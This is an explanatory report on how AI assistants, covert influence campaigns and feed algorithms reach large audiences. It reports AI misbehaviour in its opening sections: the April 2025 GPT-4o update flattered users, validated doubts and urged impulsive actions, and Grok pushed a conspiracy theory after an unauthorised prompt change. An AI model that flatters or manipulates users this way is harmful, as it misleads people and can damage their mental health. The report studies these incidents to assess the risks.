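In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

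OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault therefore lasted about five days, and the worst of it about three. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. That is an upper limit on the number affected, since many users will have asked only about things like recipes or spreadsheets, or not opened the app on those days.

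OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could be dangerous for people's mental health. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. In its accounts, OpenAI does not say how many people were harmed, so the size of the harm is unknown.

The tests before release are just as relevant to reach. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it.

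Small trials also tend to miss rare harms. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users would probably include no cases, but a release to 500 million would seriously harm about 5,000 people. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

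The second fault came from a change to a chatbot's instructions. On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that there is an organised campaign to kill white South Africans. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person responsible.

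The replies had stopped by the time xAI issued its statement, so the fault lasted less than two days and possibly only hours. xAI did not say how many replies there were or how many people saw them. The number of users would not show how many people saw them, because Grok answers in public threads on X, where people who never asked it anything can read the replies. xAI also gave no evidence on whether the episode changed anyone's views. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

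Both faults were short-lived partly because they were obvious. Users could see that Grok was talking about South Africa in a conversation about baseball. If the altered instructions had slanted its answers only when someone asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer. Neither fault involved a new, more capable model, so a safety check run only when a model becomes more capable could have missed both.

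### The same mistake a million times

If a million people ask the same assistant about an election, they may all hear the same mistake. Statisticians call such mistakes correlated errors. Many people would also hear something wrong if each asked a different acquaintance, but those mistakes would be in different directions.

Imagine that bad answers change the votes of 10,000 people out of a million. If each of those people is equally likely to move toward either candidate, independently of the others, about 5,000 will go each way, and the typical net gain for one candidate will be only about 100 votes. If they all receive the same slant, the gain will be 10,000. For cases in between, the typical net gain is

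√(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

where *n* is the number of people changed and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation between errors | Chance that two people move the same way | Typical net gain in votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

A correlation too weak to notice in individual conversations would make the net gain ten times as large. The number of people misled is the same in every row, so correlation matters most where errors can cancel, as in an election. It matters less for errors such as wrong doses of medicine, where one person's overdose doesn't offset another's underdose.

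Correlated errors are also harder to catch by comparing answers. Suppose five friends each have a 10% chance of getting the wrong date for an election. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are wrong is just under 1%. If they all rely on the same answer from an assistant, that chance is 10%, and their agreement will make them more confident.

Advice, like factual answers, can be correlated across users. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from reaching the second round of the mayoral election. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of City Council member Nithya Raman. Tactical voting works only if enough people choose the same candidate. If thousands of voters had asked the same question and received the same answer, Claude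 would have helped decide which candidate they united behind. There is no sign that this happened, and both Bass and Raman advanced.

The market for assistants is concentrated enough that many people could plausibly get the same errors. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, while about a quarter use Gemini, the next most popular. But users of one assistant don't all get the same answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adjusts its answers to the political views it infers from what users have told it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work by Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that models show less liberal bias when a user is openly conservative.

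Models' answers also change over time. A team at MIT asked a dozen leading models 12,000 election questions almost daily during the 2024 campaign and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted (reported in Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

This variation makes it less likely that everyone gets the same mistake, but it doesn't make the mistakes independent. An assistant might give one slant to all the users it takes for conservatives and another to all those it takes for liberals. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) distinguishes two dangers that fit this pattern. People who rely on similar models may come to express a narrower range of ideas, or private conversations with an agreeable model may harden the views they already hold.

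In 2025, an altered prompt pushed Grok's replies toward one subject for every user. The flattering version of GPT-4o that year also had the same flaw for every user, but agreeing with a socialist and agreeing with a libertarian pushes them in opposite directions. The average opinion might hardly move while people grew further apart, so a survey that tracked only the average would miss the effect.

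An advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can fix them for everybody. OpenAI restored the old version of its model in about a day, whereas nobody could retract bad advice given separately by a million acquaintances. But the correction has to come in time, since fixing a wrong polling date after election day doesn't help people who missed the vote because of it.

### Accurate answers also reach more people

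A large audience also multiplies the good an assistant does. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people discussed a political misconception with an AI that tried to correct it. Their agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The figure compares the same people before and after the conversation, so part of the fall may come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Even so, an effect a tenth as large would be valuable across tens of millions of users.

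Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of US adults say chatbots help keep them informed, while only 5% say chatbots make them less informed. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who used a chatbot built to explain party positions also tended to say they understood politics better. Neither result proves that people learned anything, since someone who believed a chatbot's false claim would also feel better informed.

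States United's *AI and Elections* examined how ChatGPT and Google AI answered common questions about registering and voting before the midterms. The answers were becoming more accurate but were often incomplete and inconsistent, and fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

The fair comparison is with what people would have done without the assistant. Zu points out that some of these requests would have gone to search engines, government websites or other people, and some to nobody. An incomplete answer about how to register may be worse than the official page but much better than giving up.

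A larger audience increases an assistant's benefits and harms together. Suppose that for every hundred users, an assistant corrects a false belief in three and gives one other user a false belief. With a million users, it corrects 30,000 people and misleads 10,000. With a hundred million, it corrects 3 million and misleads 1 million, and improving its accuracy by one percentage point helps a hundred times as many people as before. Popular systems therefore deserve more careful checking, but the growing number of misled users is a poor reason to keep those systems small.

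The benefits also depend on trust, which a company can lose across its whole audience at once. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs* found that the AI was 23% to 28% less effective at correcting misconceptions when participants were told it was biased against their party. A well-publicised fault could therefore leave an assistant less able to correct false beliefs long after the company had fixed the fault.

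## How far have covert influence campaigns reached, and did it matter?

A company with a popular assistant already has an audience, but people who run a covert influence campaign have to build one while hiding who they are. They often start with fake accounts that nobody follows. Some have still shown their posts to millions of people, and researchers have checked whether posts from the most famous campaign changed anyone's mind.

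### The Russian campaign of 2016

During the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts under fake American identities. Researchers and US investigators generally agree that it wanted to help Donald Trump. According to US government reports, it also wanted to deepen political divisions.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched people's survey answers to what appeared in their Twitter feeds. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them after it whether and how they had voted. The researchers listed the accounts each person followed, collected the 1.2 billion posts those accounts had sent or shared over eight months,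 and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter later tied to foreign governments. They counted an exposure whenever such a post appeared in someone's feed, because they could not tell whether the person read it.

At least one Russian post appeared in the feeds of 63% of users, which suggests a national audience of about 32 million. But 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. This table applies those shares to the roughly 51 million American adults who used Twitter.

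| Twitter users, from most to least exposed | Number of people | Share of all exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.5 million | 70% |
| Next 9% | 4.6 million | 28% |
| Next 53% | 27 million | 2% |
| Remaining 37% | 19 million | 0% |

Most of the 32 million are in the third row. Calculating roughly from the paper's totals, they averaged about 17 Russian posts each in eight months, or two a month. Even in the last month of the campaign, when the agency was busiest, users had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds, and a median of zero. They averaged 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians.

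Strong Republicans, the people Trump least needed to win over, got the most Russian posts. They had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

Other kinds of misinformation show a similar pattern. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and concludes that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a small fringe of people with strong motives to seek it out. It argues that the risk of real-world harm is greatest in that fringe and that platforms should be held accountable for what happens there.

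The Russian case fits the pattern of a concentrated audience better than the explanation that people seek such content out. Most people who saw the posts did not follow the Russian accounts. They saw posts shared by ordinary accounts they followed, and by election day such sharing produced 75% to 80% of exposures. This exposure still wasn't random, because people choose whom to follow.

### What the null result rules out

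Eady and colleagues compared each person's views before and after most of the campaign. They asked about eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, and about how far apart the candidates seemed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in people's opinions, their sense of polarisation or their votes.

A study can also find nothing because it is too small, so the researchers calculated how large a relationship their data could exclude. For 17 of 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which excludes a large effect but not one of ordinary size. They cite a large field experiment on political advertisements that found effects of around 0.01 standard deviations, far too small for their survey to detect.

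The result on voting is more informative. The best estimate was that Russian posts reduced Trump's vote share among Twitter users by 0.18 pp, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 pp to a gain of 0.78 pp. Trump won Wisconsin, which Clinton would have needed, by 0.77 pp. Only 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if Wisconsin was typical and its Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, a gain of 0.78 pp among them would be about 0.16 pp across the state's electorate. Even if all of those voters had switched from Clinton, Trump's lead would have grown by only 0.33 pp, less than half of his margin.

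The study was observational, and the people with many Russian posts in their feeds differed from everyone else. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes only some of those differences. The estimates also depend heavily on a few very exposed people, most of them committed Republicans, so they are little guide to how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The study left out images and videos, other platforms, and the alleged hacking operations meant to expose damaging information about opponents.

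A common reply is that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, which it could do without changing any votes. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, making them doubt the election. Their survey tested for polarisation but not for this kind of distrust. News coverage could also have spread the distrust to people who never saw a Russian tweet and so would not appear in any count of exposures.

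### A scale based on spread

Few campaigns will ever get a study like this, and investigators need a way to judge new ones within days. In *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Nimmo proposed grading campaigns by how far they spread, using evidence that is public as soon as the posts are. Brookings describes the scale as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in behaviour. Neither the quality of the content nor the technology behind it affects the grade.

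| Category | What puts a campaign there |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

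This scale is a working example of tiers set by reach, although its categories impose no duties. The top category, Category Six, also partly reflects severity, because a call for violence puts a campaign there even if hardly anybody sees it.

### Grades for AI-assisted campaigns

Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses his scale in its reports on the covert campaigns it finds among ChatGPT users. OpenAI assigned all the grades in the next table. They come from its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and, for the two campaigns disclosed in October, from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

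| Campaign and likely origin | Disclosed in 2026 | Grade | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | June | One | Posts on X with little or no response |
| Bogus Bylines, comments (Iran) | October | Two | Few likes, views or replies |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | August | Low Three | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Fish Food (Russia) | February | High Three | Large accounts on X and Telegram |
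| Trolling Stone (several countries) | February | Low Four | Articles on regional news sites in Argentina |
| No Bell (Russia) | February | Low Four | Articles on African news sites |
| Bogus Bylines, articles (Iran) | October | Four | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | October | Five | Press coverage in Peru and Poland, with a politician's reaction |

Dark Clark was the first campaign OpenAI had placed in Category Five. It mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators ran a "Social Research Center" through an invented person called Mia Clark and hired local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators claimed to have sent an email in the name of an education authority in Lima, telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial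 Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

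The operation might qualify for Category Six. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the operators tricked schools into holding events that propagandists could use. If schools did act on a forged email, that would seem to be the "concrete action" in Nimmo's definition. But the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value.

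ChatGPT contributed little to this campaign. The operators mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and the center's own staff seem to have produced much of its published research. The campaign reached its audience through newspapers and a politician, so the number of ChatGPT users had almost nothing to do with how far Dark Clark spread. A risk tier based on that number would have been a poor guide to the danger.

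The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to pitch them to editors under seven false names. One of the outlets that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. At the same time, the operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian, but these drew little attention.

Even the Category Four grade for the articles needs some caution. Follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, and at least one of the false journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a US political site whose staff do not review such posts before publication. Posting there is much easier than persuading a newspaper editor to publish an article.

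OpenAI did not grade one large Chinese effort. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", which employed at least hundreds of people. One operation used memes and a hashtag to attack the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi on X, YouTube and other sites. On one YouTube channel, no video about her had more than four views. By Nimmo's definitions, that operation would be in Category Two at most, because it used several platforms but shows no sign of having reached real communities on them.

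The scale also doesn't rank campaigns by audience size. Fish Food was linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. It got a Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify it. Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, had Facebook pages with a few hundred followers and posts that typically drew fewer than ten reactions. It got a Four because regional news sites ran some of its articles. This makes some sense, since a news site can reach people who would never subscribe to a propaganda channel. But a regulator would need a separate count of how many people a campaign had reached.

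A high grade also does not mean that a campaign changed more minds. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that analysts can assess influence rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what would probably have happened otherwise. Eady and colleagues tried to make that comparison for the Russian tweets of 2016. OpenAI's grades do not include it, so Dark Clark may have crossed more barriers than those tweets without affecting voters any more than they did.

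### Why some campaigns spread

One batch of posts from Fish Food comes close to a natural experiment. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, and the least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The tweets were not identical, and one batch is a small sample, but a 2,600-fold difference would be hard to explain by better wording.

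The Russian campaign of 2016 also depended on a few accounts. Eady and colleagues found that 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds. *Engaging with others*, an analysis of the agency's English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017, found that interacting with accounts outside the network was key to introducing new trolls.

Posting more does little to make up for lacking an audience. The Chinese user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify the figures, but someone describing the unit's work had little reason to understate its success.

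AI-generated text helps influence campaigns only with writing content, which was already easy. In 2024, Nimmo told NPR that AI let operators produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI has since exposed 30 covert operations over two and a half years, and Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns that get their content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

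The scale itself creates part of that pattern, because any campaign that mainstream media amplify gets at least a Four. The view counts are better evidence that fake accounts usually fail, since they don't depend on the grades. The evidence that planted articles succeed is weaker. A good test would compare how many people read them with how many saw the fake accounts' posts, but OpenAI can assign a grade without either number.

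AI may also help with distribution more than Nimmo suggested, because good English can get an article past an editor. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranian operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operator behind No Bell had similar success with "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed PhD from the University of Bergen whose name appeared on 53 articles. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed. The operator sometimes told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In one article on a Ghanaian site, somebody had deleted the dashes without replacing them, which garbled the sentences.

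If good writing is enough to persuade editors to publish a campaign's material, better models could increase the campaign's reach without gaining it any followers. AI swarms, sets of AI-controlled accounts that coordinate with little human oversight, might also eventually build large followings. In either case, a model's capability would affect the campaign's reach, so regulators could not treat the two as entirely separate.

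### Harm without a large audience

Some operators don't want a large audience. In April 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a commercial operation had used Claude to run fake personas that promoted political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic suggested assessing such operations with new measures that consider how personas build relationships and join communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes this suggestion and proposes a broader framework, arguing that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns trying to go viral. A persona that spends six months becoming a trusted member of a small professional forum might never leave the scale's Category One, even if the forum's members advise ministers.

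Harassment needs an even smaller audience. The Chinese user's reports described a campaign against Hui Bo, a government critic with about 11,000 followers on X. The operators claimed to have provoked him with abusive replies, filed thousands of complaints about his answers and created dozens of accounts imitating his. In late November 2025, X was restricting his real account, and a search for his name brought up impostor accounts. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

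Other reports in the series described dissidents who posted less or stopped entirely after such attacks. A campaign that silences one well-known critic would normally be counted as reaching one person, but it can also affect all of that critic's readers, who lose the critic's posts without ever seeing the campaign.

### The campaigns nobody caught

Everything known about these campaigns comes from the ones investigators found. AI companies can most easily catch people who use their own models, but operators can switch to other models. ChatGPT refused to help plan the operation against Takaichi, which apparently went ahead without it. The Chinese teams seem to have relied mainly on models they ran on their own computers, where no AI company could watch them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor OpenAI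 had disrupted the year before.

Carelessness seems to have exposed some of the others. Dark Clark's operators used an American company's chatbot to write to their bosses. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that this shed light on campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. The promoters of the International Burke Institute, a sham think tank, used ChatGPT for social media posts, which led OpenAI to the institute's website. Of the 36 articles investigators checked on the site, 34 had been copied from elsewhere. More disciplined operators might not have left such evidence.

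Studying only exposed operations could make covert campaigns look less effective than they are, if the most skilful operators are also the best at hiding. It could also make them look more effective, because a forged document that makes headlines attracts journalists and fact-checkers, while a fake account with four views may go unnoticed. The undetected campaigns could therefore include thousands of failures. Thirty exposed operations are not enough to tell which bias is larger, so the share of them that failed is not a reliable estimate of how often AI-assisted propaganda fails.

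The view counts were also low partly because the platforms intervened. According to the Chinese user, the platforms took down almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within the first few days. Nobody knows how far the operation would have spread if they hadn't.

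## How do feeds and network position turn a few accounts into a large audience?

Platforms limit covert campaigns by deleting fake accounts, but they also control reach more routinely by choosing which posts appear in each person's feed. Follower counts are a poor guide to how many views a post gets. Of the six Fish Food tweets that OpenAI found on X, the most popular got about one view for every four followers of the account that posted it, and the least popular got about one for every fifteen.

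An account's audience depends partly on how the platform ranks its posts and partly on who follows it, since some people can spread a message much further than others.

### How ranking changes an audience

A chronological feed, the simplest kind, shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most large platforms use a ranking algorithm, which typically predicts how likely the person is to like, share or reply to each post and puts the highest-scoring posts near the top. It can also add posts from accounts the person doesn't follow.

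Someone who follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day has 1,500 new posts to read daily. If she reads 150 of them, the feed's algorithm has chosen which tenth she sees. A follower count overstates an account's reach when its posts rank low and understates it when the algorithm shows them to people who don't follow the account.

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on chronological feeds, which allowed researchers to measure how ranking affects reach. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compares those users with a sample of users on ranked feeds. It defines the reach of a set of tweets as the number of users who encountered at least one of them, and counts a tweet as encountered if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. An amplification of 0% means that users on both kinds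 of feed were equally likely to see the tweets, while 100% means that users on ranked feeds were twice as likely.

"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" covers 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Twitter's ranking raised the reach of every major party. In Canada, it added 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the UK, it added 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing party in every country except Germany. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

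Individual politicians varied even more. Some had an amplification of 400%, while others reached fewer people on ranked feeds than on chronological ones. Two legislators with the same chronological audience could therefore have ranked audiences that differed more than fivefold.

Oddly, a politician's own amplification had no significant link with party. The explanation is that audiences overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach the same 100 people on chronological feeds, and ranking doubles each member's audience to 200. If both gain the same 100 new people, the party's reach goes from 100 to 200. If they gain different people, it goes to 300. So you can't work out how many people a group of accounts reaches by adding up their separate audiences, whether the group is a party or a network of AI accounts.

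These figures probably understate the effect of ranking. People with chronological feeds still saw posts that their friends had found on ranked feeds and shared, which made the two groups more alike.

A single account can also get an exceptional boost. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) counted how often tweets from each account appeared in people's ranked and chronological timelines, and found that ranking amplified the tweets of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, far more than anyone else's. The technology newsletter Platformer had alleged that Twitter deployed code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. The counts can't show whether anyone wrote such code.

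### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether feed ranking affects what people think as well as what they see. During the 2020 US election, they moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change.

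Another experiment in the same collaboration with Meta removed reshared posts. Resharing amplifies political news, but removing them did not detectably change people's opinions either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andrew Guess.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the feed more selectively. They built a browser extension that reordered the feed on X before the user saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party and support for political violence, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts in participants' normal feeds met that threshold.

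The experiment involved 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. After three days with their usual feeds, some participants spent a week with hostile posts pushed far down, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. Others got extra hostile posts, which raised their exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University.

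Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term trend in American politics. But the 95% intervals run from about 0.2 to 4.1 points and from 0.2 to 4.8, so the real effects could be very small. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this had faded by the final survey.

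Almost three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X. It also did not significantly change how long they spent there or how often they liked and reposted posts. A platform could therefore make a similar change for everyone without users noticing and without a clear sign in its usual engagement statistics.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users to use either the ranked feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. About three quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

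This table shows the change compared with people who kept their old feed. None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Has a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | −7.4 pp | +0.8 pp |
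| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |

The group that could turn the algorithm off had three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the missing effects. Gauthier and colleagues think the last row explains much of the difference. The ranked feed showed people more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. Some users then followed conservative activists they found there. People who go back to a chronological feed still follow the same accounts, so they continue to see many of the same posts.

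The researchers checked this by looking at what participants' chronological feeds would contain after the experiment. The chronological feeds of people who had started using the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

However, the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but these people may also have had personality traits that made them respond differently. The effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

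### Why exposure and attitudes don't always move together

Persistent follows could explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. Its participants had already used the ranked feeds, so any effect on whom they followed had probably happened before the experiment began. Removing the algorithm at that point measures how quickly its influence fades rather than how much influence it had.

The Meta experiment also changed several things at once. More untrustworthy content and less incivility in a feed could push people in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, then asked participants how much they disliked it.

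The results also depend on which questions researchers ask. Like the Meta study, the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. If they had asked only about those things, they would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect. Views on a current war or a criminal case are probably easier to change in seven weeks than a party loyalty held for twenty years.

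All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's unchanged. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, politicians and journalists might start writing different posts to suit it, and an experiment on individuals would miss that. The measured effects could therefore be smaller than those of a platform-wide change. They could also be larger, because Gauthier and colleagues recruited only active users of X, and people who rarely open the app would see fewer of the posts the algorithm selects.

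Even a shift of a few points could matter, because a change in ranking reaches all of a platform's existing users at almost no extra cost.

### Ten accounts in a small town

When the algorithm changes whom people follow, it also changes the network through which posts travel. A made-up example shows why an account's place in that network matters. Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev are teachers who all follow one another. Gus, Hana, Ian and Jo are nurses who also all follow one another. Fay and Dev follow each other, and so do Fay and Gus. Ed and Ana follow each other, and Ed has no other contacts.

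An account's *degree* is the number of links it has. Ana's degree is four, Fay's is two and Ed's is one. Degree is the simplest measure of *centrality*, or how important an account's position is in the network. Another measure is the average number of steps from an account to all the others, which is 1.9 for Fay, 2.3 for Ana and 3.2 for Ed. Fay's lower average makes her more central than Ana by this measure, even though she has half as many links. Fay is also a *bridge*, because she connects two groups that would otherwise be separate. Ed is on the *periphery*, the edge of the network where accounts have few links.

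Suppose that everyone who sees a message reposts it, and that each step takes an hour.

| Hours since posting | People reached if Ana posts | People reached if Fay posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |

Ana's message spreads faster at first, but Fay's reaches both groups by the second hour. If Fay doesn't repost Ana's message, no nurse will see it.

On real platforms, most people don't repost most of what they see. If each person in the town has a one in ten chance of reposting, Ana's message reaches 4.1 people on average and Fay's reaches 2.6. A large following therefore helps more with ordinary posts, while a bridging position helps more with posts that people are eager to share. A regulator would need to know something about the accounts' content before ranking them by position.

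An account's impact can depend as much on who its followers are as on how many it has. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* estimated that automated Twitter accounts promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per account than other automated accounts. This is probably because most of their followers already agreed with them.

### Whether bots reach central positions

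Someone who runs automated accounts, or bots, can create thousands of them but can't simply give them a good position in the network. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected 13.6 million tweets from 2016 and 2017 that linked to articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations considered unreliable. In a random sample of the accounts that shared these links, their software classified 6% as bots, and those accounts had posted 31% of the tweets.

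Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. They also tended to mention people with many followers, presumably to get reposts. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. Human users retweeted unreliable articles from bots almost as often as from other humans.

Shao and colleagues suggest that early activity by bots helps articles go viral, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They examined the timing only for the 1,000 most viral stories, so bots might have been just as quick to share thousands of articles that never went viral. Bots also act faster than people, so they would be among the first to share almost anything.

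*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) compares bots with all other accounts in two political conversations on Twitter. One was about France's Yellow Vest protests in 2018, with about 880,000 users, and the other was about Catalonia's independence referendum in 2017, with about 630,000. The paper measures an account's centrality by how often other users retweeted it.

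In both cases, the most central accounts were those that Twitter had verified as being of public interest and that showed some automated behaviour. They made up less than 1% of users, and most belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures. Unverified bots retweeted other people more than expected, but they received only slightly more retweets than ordinary human accounts after the researchers adjusted for things like follower numbers.

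The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shao and colleagues simulated removing accounts from the network that spread unreliable articles. Removing the most influential accounts reduced retweets the most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Bots can produce a large share of the posts about a subject without holding the most influential positions in the network. They can also matter because there are so many of them. In the French and Catalan conversations, unverified bots together posted more than the verified accounts and interacted with more people.

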